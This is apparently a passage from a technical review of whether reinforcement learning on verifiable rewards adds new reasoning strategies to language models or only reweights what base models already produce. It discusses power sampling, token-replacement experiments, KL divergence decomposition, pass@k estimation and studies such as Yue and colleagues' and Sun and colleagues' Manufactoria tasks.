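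Exact samples might not help either. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) examines when a larger exponent improves accuracy, using the gap $\delta$ between the average log-likelihoods of correct and incorrect answers. If $P$ is the accuracy of the power distribution, differentiating it with respect to $\alpha$ gives

$$\frac{dP}{d\alpha} = P(1-P)\,\delta(\alpha).$$

Sharpening helps on a problem when correct answers are more probable on average than wrong ones, and hurts when they are less probable. It may often hurt on hard problems, because a correct solution can require more steps and so be longer. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the RL-trained model's AIME answers averaged 6,504 tokens and the base model's averaged 3,248. The power distribution shifts probability toward short answers, which would make the longer ones less likely.

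Other studies are more favourable to power sampling. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reproduced Karan and Du's results and concluded that sampling from the base model can recover a substantial part of the gains from training. Power sampling also improved a model already trained with GRPO, but by less than it improved the base model, as expected if GRPO had already done some of the sharpening. In *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026), a related sampler applied to Qwen2.5-Math-7B beat GRPO by 8.5 percentage points on HumanEval (programming tasks) and by 2.5 points on GPQA (advanced science questions).

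These findings don't contradict the AIME result. The GRPO model in the second comparison was trained on mathematics, so the programming and science tests measured how well that training transferred to other subjects. Its accuracy on MATH500, the test closest to its training, was 78.5%, below the 84.4% that Zhang and colleagues reached with a different base model and training set. Power sampling can look like a substitute for reinforcement learning when the tasks are easier or the trained model is weaker, but it has not been one on the hardest mathematics in these studies.

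### Borrowed tokens and a forced opening

Zhang and colleagues then tested how much of the gain they could recover by replacing a few tokens. Their method, RL-replace, uses the RL-trained model's token only where the two models' first choices differ, which happened for about 4% of the tokens. It raised accuracy on the 120 AIME problems to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training (95% confidence interval 77% to 109%). The answers also grew to an average of 6,217 tokens, almost as long as the RL-trained model's.

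The base model generated the other 96% of the tokens, but they can't be attributed to it alone. Both models ranked the same token first at each of those positions, so the RL-trained model would often have generated the same token.

The first borrowed token was always "Alright". It usually replaced "To", as in "To solve the problem", or a stray "Assistant" that apparently continued the prompt's format. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", with no further help, raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 13.2%, an increase equal to 35% of the gain from training. The word contains no mathematics, but it may lead the base model to imitate more careful writers and so produce better solutions by itself.

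The later tokens contributed more. With the same opening, RL-replace solved another 5.2% of attempts. As a control, Zhang and colleagues kept the opening and inserted the base model's first choice at each disagreement, so the RL-trained model determined only where the tokens were inserted. Accuracy was 14.7%, about half of the total gain from training. The rest of the gain depended on which token the RL-trained model chose.

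They could not reproduce this benefit with simple rules. The RL-trained model wrote "Wait" 5.7 times per answer and the base model 0.3 times, but forcing "Wait" whenever the base model began a new section after a formula reduced accuracy to 4.5%. Most of the useful replacements may have been less conspicuous than "Wait". Zhang and colleagues examined 38 correct answers to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. Of 9,099 replacements that changed the text, about three quarters were ordinary changes of wording, and only 2% involved opening or pause words.

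In one answer to one of those problems, a replaced token led the mixed model to correct a mistake. The problem is to count the pairs of integers between −100 and 100 that satisfy $12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$. The left side factors into $(3x+2y)(4x-3y)$, which gives one family of 67 pairs and another of 51. The mixed model first added these to get 118. The base model's preferred next token would have started a new section heading, but the RL-trained model's was "Wait". The text that followed checked whether the families overlapped, found that both contained $(0,0)$, and corrected the total to 117. Most of that text was sampled from the base model, so the base model could carry out the check once it had begun. In an answer to a geometry problem, "Wait" introduced a justified doubt about an assumption, but the model kept the assumption.

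The study's subtitle refers to "a few decisions the base model would not make". In the experiments, this means only that the RL-trained model chose a token that was not the base model's first choice. Such a token is not necessarily rare under the base model. Even the 16 failures on the problem about pairs are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 17%. Zhang and colleagues say their findings do not establish that reinforcement learning creates reasoning paths unavailable to the base model.

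Read this way, the subtitle is compatible with the Qwen team's description of the changes as a choice among tokens that were already plausible, since a second-ranked token with a probability of 0.2 is plausible but not what the base model would usually write. Both studies also find that swapping a small share of tokens transfers most of the improvement. They differ more over whether the base model's own probabilities could be used to find the better choices. The Qwen team emphasises that the base model can still reach the better paths, whereas Zhang and colleagues show that favouring its most probable outputs doesn't reliably lead to them.

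The two studies also differ on where the changes occur. Zhang and colleagues could use the base model's uncertainty alone to locate most of the positions with the largest KL divergence. The Qwen team found a similar pattern for SimpleRL, but DAPO also changed many predictions the base model had been confident about. The training method may explain the difference, since DAPO permits larger changes to improbable tokens.

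### An illustration with 38 choices

Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the 38 substituted tokens in the SimpleRL experiment had a probability of 0.2 under the base model. The probability that the base model would make all 38 choices is

$$0.2^{38} \approx 3 \times 10^{-27}.$$

The base model already succeeded in about 8% of its attempts, so the sequence's low probability does not prove that the model could never solve the problems that way. If success had required all 38 choices, the model's success rate could not have exceeded $3 \times 10^{-27}$, so many other sequences of choices must lead to correct answers. If each successful sequence were as improbable as this one, it would take about $3 \times 10^{25}$ of them to make up the 8%.

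The 38 choices have a total surprisal of 61 nats, but the rise in accuracy from 8.2% to 25.5% makes a correct answer only about three times as likely, which adds about 1.1 nats to its log probability. Most of the 61 nats comes from specifying one sequence among a vast number that would also have worked. Finding out whether the RL-trained model also uses a different approach more often would require grouping those sequences by method.

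The 8% is an average over 30 problems, and the base model may solve a few of them often and the rest never. The illustration shows how, on problems that the base model sometimes solves, it can have a reasonable chance of success even though a particular sequence of tokens is improbable. It does not apply to problems that the base model never solves, because the success rate on those is zero.

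## How often the base model uses the same strategy

Grouping outputs by method replaces many tiny probabilities with a few larger ones. Suppose a rule assigns every possible output to exactly one class. The strategy-level frequency $P(c)$ of a class $c$ is the sum of the base model's probabilities for the outputs in it, and $Q(c)$ is the same sum under the RL-trained model. Each sum is the probability that a sample from that model falls in the class, so a researcher can estimate it by counting samples, without computing likelihoods.

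### Dividing the divergence

The probability of an output is the frequency of its class multiplied by the output's probability within the class. For an output $y$ in class $c$, the log-likelihood ratio therefore has two parts:

$$\ln \frac{q(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)} = \ln \frac{Q(c)}{P(c)} + \ln \frac{q(y \mid x, c)}{p(y \mid x, c)}.$$

Averaging over the RL-trained model's outputs gives

$$D(q \,\|\, p) = D(Q \,\|\, P) + \sum_c Q(c)\, D\big(q(\cdot \mid x, c) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x, c)\big).$$

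The first term measures the change in how often the model uses each strategy. The second measures changes among outputs that use the same strategy, such as in wording, length and detail. Neither term can be negative, so the first never exceeds the total.

It can be a very small part of the total. Two models that differ by an average of 0.05 nats per token have a divergence of 250 nats over 5,000 tokens. If training also raises one strategy from 30% to 90%, and all other outputs form a second class, the strategy term is

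$$0.9 \ln \frac{0.9}{0.3} + 0.1 \ln \frac{0.1}{0.7} \approx 0.79 \text{ nats}.$$

The other 249 nats come from differences within the two classes.

A small total divergence can therefore rule out a new strategy, but a large one doesn't prove that the strategy is new. If the RL-trained model always uses a certain strategy, the strategy term is $-\ln P(c)$. This term can't exceed the total divergence $D$, so the base model must have used the strategy with probability at least $e^{-D}$. Picking the best of a thousand attempts gives a divergence of 5.9 nats, for which the minimum is 0.27%. For 250 nats, the minimum is about $10^{-109}$, which is too low to rule out a new strategy.

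### Sampling, sorting and counting

To estimate how often the base model uses a strategy, a researcher samples it many times on the same prompt, classifies each output by strategy and counts the results. A simple rule, such as searching for a particular word, is quick and repeatable but checks only the wording. Human readers can follow an argument but can't read many outputs. A second language model can classify thousands, but someone has to check its labels against human ones.

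Sorting errors matter most for rare strategies. If a judge detects a share $s$ of the outputs that use a strategy and wrongly flags a share $e$ of the rest, the observed frequency is

$$P_{\text{obs}} = sP + e(1 - P).$$

With $s = 0.9$ and $e = 0.02$, an observed frequency of 3% corresponds to a true frequency of about 1.1%. The judge would flag 2% of outputs even if the base model never used the strategy, so people should read the flagged outputs before concluding that the base model already used it.

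The count itself is also uncertain. If 30 of 100 outputs use a strategy, the usual 95% interval for its frequency runs from about 21% to 39%. If none of $n$ outputs uses it, the frequency may still be above zero. The chance of seeing no examples is $(1-P)^n$, and setting this to 5% gives the upper bound

$$P = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because $-\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly 3. The bound is 4.6% for 64 samples and 0.3% for 1,024. Thus a sequence of search queries that never appeared among the starting model's 64 attempts in the experiment by Zhai and colleagues could still have had a frequency of several per cent. Showing that a strategy is rarer than one in a million takes about three million samples without a single example.

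### Correct answers as a class

The class that researchers count most often is the set of outputs with a correct answer. If these have a total probability $P$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-P)^k.$$

Drawing $k$ samples and checking for a success gives only a yes or a no for each problem, so the estimate is noisy. Yue and colleagues use a better method that Chen and colleagues proposed in 2021 for code generation. They draw $n \geq k$ samples, count the number $m$ of correct ones, and compute

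$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-m}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ samples that contain no correct answer. Each group amounts to $k$ independent attempts, so the estimator is right on average. Putting the observed success rate into the first formula instead gives values that are too low on average. With one correct answer in four samples, for example, the estimator gives a pass@2 of 0.5, while the first formula gives 0.44.

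Yue and colleagues set $n$ to the largest $k$ on each of their curves, usually between 128 and 1,024. When $k = n$, the estimator is 1 if any sample is correct and 0 otherwise. A high pass@k is also weak evidence that the model succeeds often, since a success rate of 0.3% already gives a pass@1,024 of about 95%.

Some correct answers come from wrong reasoning, which becomes a serious problem when $k$ is large. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniformly random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time.

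Programming tasks largely avoid this problem, because a guessed program would hardly ever pass all the unit tests. For mathematics, Yue and colleagues tried to remove problems that are easy to guess. They asked Qwen2.5-7B to answer each AIME24 problem without reasoning, and discarded any problem it occasionally got right, in fewer than about 5% of attempts. This left 18 of the 30 problems. They then read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, where average accuracy was below 5%. The base model had answered seven of these, and five of the six unambiguous cases included at least one valid chain of reasoning. For the RL-trained model, the figure was four out of six. On the easier GSM8K problems, the figures were 24 out of 25 for the base model and 23 out of 25 for the RL-trained one.

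These checks are good evidence that the base model can reason its way to most of these answers, but they don't measure how often it does, because one valid chain among hundreds of attempts was enough to pass.

The label "correct reasoning" is hard to apply. Yue and colleagues give an example of a correct chain from the base model, which solves a problem about how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. The solution adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 but gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then subtracts 437 and 468 as if they added up to 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so the solution reaches the correct answer, 73. Whether it counts as correct reasoning depends on whether the label requires only a valid method or also requires that there be no mistakes.

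### Python code in mathematical answers

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how often Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code while solving the 500 problems in MATH500. They counted an answer as "code reasoning" if it contained the string "python". The model could not run programs, so it wrote the supposed output itself. When asked for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3), it wrote a short program, gave the output as 10.816653826391969, and finished with the correct answer, $3\sqrt{13}$.

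Before training, 65.0% of the base model's answers used code. Shao and colleagues then trained the model using GRPO with random rewards, giving each answer a 50% chance of a reward regardless of its content. The share of answers with code eventually reached 95.6%. Accuracy rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when the rewards depended on correctness. Training made a common strategy nearly universal, and the strategy term for this change is only 0.28 nats.

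That figure uses frequencies averaged over 500 problems, and the model may have used code almost always on some and hardly ever on others. Calculating the strategy term for each problem and then averaging would give a value at least as large.

The shift towards code explains part of the improvement. Before training, 60.9% of answers with code were correct, compared with 28.0% of answers without it. At those rates, the increase in code would have raised overall accuracy by about 10 points, a little under half of the gain. This is a rough estimate, because the model may have used code mainly on easier problems. Accuracy also rose without any training, from 49.4% to 64.4%, when Shao and colleagues made the model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python."

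With correct rewards, code use first rose and then fell. By step 150, the number of answers with code had dropped from 325 to 237, while accuracy had risen to 78.2%. The strategy term for this change is about 0.06 nats, less than a quarter of the term for random rewards, even though accuracy rose more. Most of the improvement must have happened within the two classes, perhaps through changes of approach that a search for "python" can't detect.

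Training moved some other models away from code. Qwen2.5-7B, which is not specialised in mathematics, used code in 92.2% of its answers before training but was more accurate without it. Problems on which it switched from code to ordinary language accounted for 93.9% of its improvement. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports a similar decline in code on logic puzzles when the rewards were correct. OLMo2-7B and two instruction-tuned Llama models wrote no code in their 500 answers, so on average they probably used it less than 0.6% of the time, and training did not lead them to start using it.

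Researchers disagree about how random rewards could help at all. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, the rule in GRPO that limits how far an update can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.85 can't reach the upper limit, which would be 1.02, while a token with a probability of 0.02 reaches it at 0.024. The rule therefore favours choices that were already probable. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) treats the question as open and lists two rival explanations: the strength of the starting model, and contamination, meaning that the test problems had appeared in that model's training data.

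Contamination would also change what the classes mean. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training with spurious rewards leads Qwen2.5 models to retrieve memorised answers. If so, some answers that contain Python may have been recalled rather than worked out with the code. Recall is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Shao and colleagues found that the model remained accurate when the numbers in familiar problems changed.

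### Self-checking before reinforcement learning

Self-reflection, which drew attention to DeepSeek-R1, also appears in some base models. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) compared Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*. They used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, one way to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 is $(30 - 25 + 3) \times 4$. They used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to identify four behaviours in the answers: checking results, abandoning a failing approach, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target.

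Before reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four behaviors more often than Llama and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. Both small models started with similarly low scores and received the same training, but Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama only 30%. Checking and backtracking became more common in Qwen as it improved.

To test whether these behaviours mattered, Gandhi and colleagues first trained Llama on examples that contained them. Reinforcement learning then brought Llama to Qwen's level, even when all the example solutions were wrong. When the examples contained meaningless filler of the same length instead, Llama stayed at about 30–35%, so extra length alone does not explain the result. In this game, at least, how often a model uses a behaviour before reinforcement learning seems to affect what the training can achieve.

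Yue and colleagues cite work by Liu and colleagues (2025), among others, as suggesting that reflective behaviour comes from the base model. The flawed solution about the town's residents shows such behaviour when it reaches a negative number of residents, notes that this is impossible, and starts again.

Gandhi and colleagues' results also illustrate two problems with counting behaviours. First, Gandhi and colleagues appear to report the average number of times a behaviour occurs per answer, not the share of answers that use it. An average of one check per answer could mean one check in every answer or ten checks each in a tenth of them. Second, a behaviour can change form. Late in training, Qwen stopped writing comments such as "8\*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one combination after another until it found the solution. A judge that looks for explicit comments would record a decline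 in checking, although the model was still comparing its attempts with the target.

An answer can also show several of the four behaviours at once, so the behaviours can't serve directly as the classes in the KL split. Each combination would need its own class, which makes 16 classes.

### Strategies too rare to count

When a strategy is too rare to appear in a feasible number of samples, a researcher may be able to extrapolate from other prompts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for predicting how a model will behave over many more queries than its developers can test. The method estimates each query's elicitation probability, the share of outputs that show a given behaviour. This is the strategy-level frequency for that query. The method then predicts the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set of queries of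 the same kind.

The method converts each elicitation probability $P$ into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln P)$, and ranks the queries. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that the top scores should lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of their rank. If one query in $n$ has a score above $\psi_n$, then

$$\ln \frac{1}{n} = a\psi_n + b.$$

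Jones and colleagues fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores and extend the line to larger $n$. Suppose that one prompt in 100 has a frequency of at least $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-4}$. The surprisal of the behaviour then falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2 nats. On a straight line, each further tenfold increase in prompts multiplies it by 2/3 again, so one prompt in 10,000 should have a frequency of at least 0.2%, and one in 100,000 at least 1.7%.

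Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. The forecasts are sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test because each relies on a line fitted to only ten points.

Most of these experiments used the probability of a specific output or keyword, which is easy to compute but misses other ways of saying the same thing. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues instead sampled at least 100 outputs per query and counted those that contained a keyword. The top scores again followed roughly straight lines, and the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude.

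The method can help show whether a base model would readily use a strategy on at least one of many similar problems. It can't estimate how often the model would use the strategy on a single problem where it never appeared. The method also needs some queries with non-zero counts. When fewer than ten queries had non-zero counts, Jones and colleagues increased the number of outputs per query to 500.

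For a single prompt, one can also use importance sampling, which draws samples from the RL-trained model, where the strategy may be common, and corrects for the difference between the models. The base model's frequency is the average, over the RL-trained model's samples, of $p(y \mid x)/q(y \mid x)$, the base model's probability divided by the RL-trained model's, for outputs that use the strategy and zero for the rest. Jones and colleagues suggest a version of this to reduce the compute their method needs. Importance sampling is unreliable for long outputs. If the models diverge by 250 nats, most of the ratios are around $e^{-250}$, and the true average may depend almost entirely on outputs that the RL-trained model hardly ever produces.

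### Choosing the classes

The main objection to counting strategies is that the result depends on how one groups outputs into strategies. In the toy model of remarks about the number 7, the strategy term is 0.95 nats, the whole divergence, if outputs are grouped by whether they call it prime or odd, but zero if they are grouped by whether they begin with "Seven" or "It". Splitting classes can never lower the strategy term. It is zero when all outputs are in one class and equals the full KL divergence when every string has its own class, which brings back the problem that counting strategies was supposed to solve.

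A researcher who has already seen the outputs could therefore choose classes that support either conclusion. The best safeguard is to fix the classes before looking at the RL-trained model's outputs and to report results at several levels of detail. The following table uses invented figures for a geometry problem, with 1,024 samples from each model. Each row compares one class with all other outputs.

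| Class | Base model | RL-trained model | Strategy term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any geometric method | 20% | 60% | 0.38 nats |
| Similar triangles | 5% | 50% | 0.83 nats |
| Similar triangles after extending one side | no examples (below 0.3%) | 40% | at least 1.7 nats |

Read alone, the first row suggests that training made a familiar approach three times as common, while the last suggests that it produced a new one. Together, the rows show that a variation within a familiar family of methods went from rare or absent to common. The frequencies are the same whether or not we call that variation a new strategy, which is partly a question of definition.

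Classes fixed in advance can't include a strategy that no one has thought of, so the scheme needs a class for everything else. If that class grows from 2% to 20% of samples after training, researchers have to read the outputs in it. They should measure any new class they create on fresh samples from both models, because they created it after reading the first set.

### Choosing the prompt

How often the base model uses a strategy also depends on the prompt, so a strategy that looks rare under one prompt may be common under another. Shao and colleagues tested the base Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five prompts, and its accuracy on MATH500 ranged from 49.4% with the default prompt to 68.8% with a passage of meaningless Latin placeholder text. This 19.4-point difference is almost as large as the gain from training with random rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also notes that these models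 are sensitive to prompt formatting.

Comparing models without worked examples in the prompt, as Yue and colleagues do, shows what training changed under those conditions but may underestimate what the base model can do. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that if reinforcement learning improves reasoning, the trained model should at least outperform a base model that has a few worked examples in its prompt. The same standard makes sense for strategies. If training raises the use of a strategy from 1% to 90% under the original prompt, but the base model already uses it 85% of the time when the prompt contains unrelated worked examples, training has mainly changed the model's default behaviour.

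The worked examples must not demonstrate the strategy, or the test would measure whether the base model can copy it. Similarly, telling the model to use Python shows whether it can write useful code, but not how often it would do so without being told to. Researchers can report these two results separately, using prompts they chose before seeing the counts.

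## Problems that only the RL-trained model solves

If an RL-trained model solves a problem that its base model never solves, the training has probably added something, whatever the likelihood of the solution's wording. Testing this only requires counting correct answers. But a test can only show that the base model failed in a limited number of attempts, and the published results differ in their budgets, tasks and rewards as well as in their conclusions.

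### When the base model catches up

Yue and colleagues compared the pass@k curves of base and RL-trained models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. For mathematics, they used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and allowed 128 to 1,024 attempts per problem. For programming, they started from instruction-tuned and distilled models. The RL-trained models did better with a single attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts.

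Curves can cross in this way even if no success rate falls to zero. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems in 5% of its attempts, and training raises the rate to 60% on seven of them but lowers it to 0.1% on the other three. Average accuracy rises from 5% to 42%. But with 256 attempts per problem, the base model would almost certainly solve all ten, while the RL-trained model would solve fewer than eight on average. With 3,000 attempts per problem, the RL-trained model would have a 95% chance of solving each of the other three.

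An average curve also hides which problems a model gains and loses. A model that gains ten problems and loses fifteen has the same total as one that only loses five, so the lists of solved problems are more informative than the curves. On AIME24, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems and its RL-trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. On about 50 LiveCodeBench programming problems, training added one problem to the solved list and removed four.

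The AIME24 list therefore contains no problem that training might have made solvable. It is weaker evidence that training made problems unsolvable. An exact sign test counts only the problems that exactly one model solved, and gives the probability that fair coin flips would split them at least as unevenly. On AIME24, where the base model alone solved four problems and the RL-trained model alone solved none, that probability is 12.5%. For the LiveCodeBench problems, it is 37.5%.

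Longer training provides better evidence of narrowing. Over 450 steps of GRPO, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on 821 held-out competition problems rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, while its pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%, a net loss of about 43 problems. Most of the fall came after step 150, when pass@256 was still 68.3%.

RL-trained models sometimes score higher than the base model at high $k$, even in these experiments. When Yue and colleagues compared six RL algorithms, all six trained models had a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model on MATH500, and three did on the held-out problems. The largest lead was six problems, which is too few to suggest new abilities.

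Part of the narrowing comes from how researchers sample. Yue and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 for both models, but RL training had concentrated the trained model's outputs, so its attempts were more alike. When they raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

Yue and colleagues also tested a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled from the solutions of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. Its pass@k curve stayed well above the base model's at every number of attempts. Pass@k can therefore detect when training widens the range of problems a model can solve, so the absence of such a gap after RL isn't just a consequence of using that metric.

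### Twenty-nine problems from a school-level test

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined 29 GSM8K word problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B answered incorrectly under greedy decoding but correctly after RL training. When they sampled the base model 64 times on each problem, it solved all 29, even though comparing only the single answers would have made every one look new.

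| Attempts per problem | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the 29 problems solved by the base model | 23.5% | 60% | 78% | 91% | 97% | 100% |

This rules out novelty for these 29 problems, but the test was easy for the base model. Du and colleagues chose problems on which the model's single deterministic answer was wrong, but nearly a quarter of its sampled answers to them were right. A problem with a 23.5% success rate has about one chance in 28 million of remaining unsolved after 64 attempts. Although the base model solved all 29, some must have been harder than that, since 16 attempts would otherwise have solved almost 99% of them.

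In a separate experiment, Du and colleagues measured how much of an apparent gain came from formatting. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and computed a strict score, which required a correct answer in the requested format, and a lenient score, which required only a correct answer. After short training, the share of answers in the right format rose from 9.2% to 53.3% and the strict score rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, while the lenient score changed much less.

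They could reproduce this effect without RL by using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's internal activity into features people can often interpret. The features that training had strengthened mostly concerned arithmetic symbols, mathematical formatting and breaks between steps. Adding these features to the base model's activity raised its strict score to 19.2%.

Training for another 2,000 steps had a larger effect, raising the lenient score from 30.0% to 40.8%, which better formatting cannot explain. The newly solved problems could still be ones that the starting model sometimes solves, as with the 29 GSM8K problems.

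### Correct answers with wrong reasoning

Wen and colleagues (2025) replied to Yue and colleagues in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They count an attempt as successful only if its reasoning is correct as well as its answer. If a model gives the correct answer with probability $P$, and a share $v$ of its correct answers have valid reasoning, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts becomes

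$$1 - (1 - vP)^k.$$

For a problem that the base model only guesses, $v$ is zero, so the stricter score is zero however many attempts the model makes. For a problem that it sometimes solves properly, the effect depends on $k$. If $P$ is 2% and $v$ is 30%, the stricter rule lowers the chance of success at 16 attempts from 28% to 9%. At 1,024 attempts, the chance under the stricter rule is still 99.8%. The rule can therefore change which model leads at moderate budgets, but at large budgets most of the problems that the base model sometimes solves properly still count as solved.

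Yue and colleagues' manual checks of AIME24 solutions suggest that guessing inflated both models' totals, but the samples are too small to tell whether it helped the base model more. In visual reasoning, seven of eight hard problems had at least one valid solution from each model. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, where the base models caught up too.

Checking the reasoning also introduces errors. If a model reaches the correct answer 20 times by invalid reasoning, and a judge wrongly accepts 5% of such solutions, the judge has a 64% chance of accepting at least one, which is enough to count the problem as solved. A judge that works well for single answers may therefore be too lenient for pass@1,024.

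Later papers cite Wen and colleagues for seemingly opposite conclusions. Du and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that RLVR improves reasoning, while Zhai and colleagues cite it alongside Yue and colleagues as arguing that RLVR only redistributes probability. Wen and colleagues' title supports the first reading, but the two claims are compatible, because training can make valid reasoning much more frequent on problems that the base model could already solve.

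### Programs that the base model never wrote

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) disputes the view that reinforcement learning cannot exceed the limits of the base model. The paper attributes this view to Yue and colleagues and to Wu and colleagues' *The Invisible Leash*, which it describes as a theoretical argument for the view.

The practical reason for such a limit is that GRPO learns from differences in reward between attempts at the same problem. If the reward is pass-or-fail and all 16 attempts in a group fail, they get the same score, and the model learns nothing from them. At a success rate of 0.01%, only about one group in 625 contains a success.

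Sampling limits RL training more than the training objective does. Yue and colleagues used a KL penalty of strength $\beta = 0.001$ in one experiment. With that penalty, the model that is optimal under the objective has odds of success $e^{1000}$, or about $10^{434}$, times those of the base model. It would solve a problem almost every time even if the base model's success rate were $10^{-100}$. Real training can't come close to this optimum if it never samples a correct solution.

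Sun and colleagues avoided this problem by rewarding partial success first. They created programming tasks based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The tasks use a text-based programming language that Sun and colleagues invented, so the model could not have seen solutions in it. A program can remove the colour at the front of a robot's tape and route the robot by that colour, or add a colour at the end. In the HAS family of tasks, a program must accept a tape only if it contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

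The starting model, the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts each. For any one problem, its success rate could still be as high as 2.3%. The bound for the whole family is much tighter, because all 12,800 attempts failed. If the success rates of the 100 problems are $P_1, \ldots, P_{100}$ and their average is $\bar{P}$, the chance of no successes is

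$$\prod_{i=1}^{100} (1 - P_i)^{128} \le e^{-12{,}800\,\bar{P}}.$$

With 95% confidence, the average success rate was therefore below 3/12,800, or about 0.023%.

Ordinary GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress. Each training step used 48 problems with 16 attempts per problem, so at the upper-bound success rate of 0.023%, the model would have produced a correct program about once every six steps. The actual rate was probably lower, or successes this rare were not enough to learn from.

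Sun and colleagues then rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed. This reward levelled off after about 100 steps, when fewer than one program in 10,000 passed every test. At that point, they switched to the pass-or-fail reward. For about another 450 steps, fewer than 1% of programs passed, and then the success rate suddenly rose to nearly 100%. The trained model also solved the 100 test problems.

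The sudden rise has been described as the moment when the model discovered the key strategy. Gradual improvement could produce a similar curve, for example if a program requires 20 independent decisions that must all be right.

| Accuracy of each decision | Chance that the whole program is correct |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.004% |
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 99% | 82% |

Under these assumptions, steady progress on individual decisions would leave the success rate close to zero for a long time and then raise it steeply. The starting model would still have written a correct complete program only once in about 27,000 attempts, so the program would have been practically unavailable to it. Amani and colleagues describe this kind of novelty.

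This makes HAS the strongest case here for a new ability, but it is less clear that the model learned a new method. A program can recognise a pattern by tracking how much of it has appeared so far, which is a standard technique in computer science. Sun and colleagues say that the puzzles require strategies unlike those of conventional programming, but they also compare the game's logic to finite-state automata, the textbook machines that work this way. Training may therefore have taught the model to express a familiar method in an unfamiliar language. One test would be to put several solved Manufactoria problems from other families in the starting model's prompt.

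Another experiment suggests that the model builds on related skills. Sun and colleagues first trained the model on basic families and then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty, instead of rewarding partial success. One intermediate family involved recognising patterns, and the other treating the colours as binary digits and comparing numbers. The model then learned HAS almost completely after the pattern family, but not after the number family. If the result holds for other task families, what a model can learn next depends on both the difficulty of the target and the components the model has already mastered.

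Partial rewards did not always work. In PREPEND, a harder family, the model passed somewhat more test cases but never wrote a program that passed them all.

Sun and colleagues also trained the model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. The model could already solve some of the basic problems, so they used only the pass-or-fail reward. After training on separate skills such as moving boxes and gravity, it solved 60–70% of problems that combined those skills in ways not seen in training, compared with almost none before. Its success rate stayed near zero on problems with special starting conditions that make the motion exactly periodic. Combining known skills seems to have been much easier for the model than finding a qualitatively different solution.

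These findings are compatible with Yue and colleagues' results in mathematics. Their training rewarded only complete success, on problems that the base models often solved at least once in many attempts. Sun and colleagues chose tasks that the starting model consistently failed, and they rewarded partial progress. A pass-or-fail reward would not have improved the model on those tasks.

### Longer training and unfamiliar answer formats

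Most RL experiments use far fewer steps than their developers could run, so a failure to find new abilities may reflect short training. Sun and colleagues cite *ProRL* (2025), a study of prolonged training, as evidence that RL can extend what a model can solve. They point to its results on two-dimensional puzzles made of letters, on which the base model performed poorly. The base model's exact success rate matters a great deal, because a model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 95% chance of solving a puzzle within 300 attempts.

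*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer project at NVIDIA. The researchers started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning, and trained it for about 16,000 GPU hours over eight successive runs on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They repeatedly replaced the reference model in the KL penalty with a recent version of the trained model, so the penalty no longer held the model close to its starting point.

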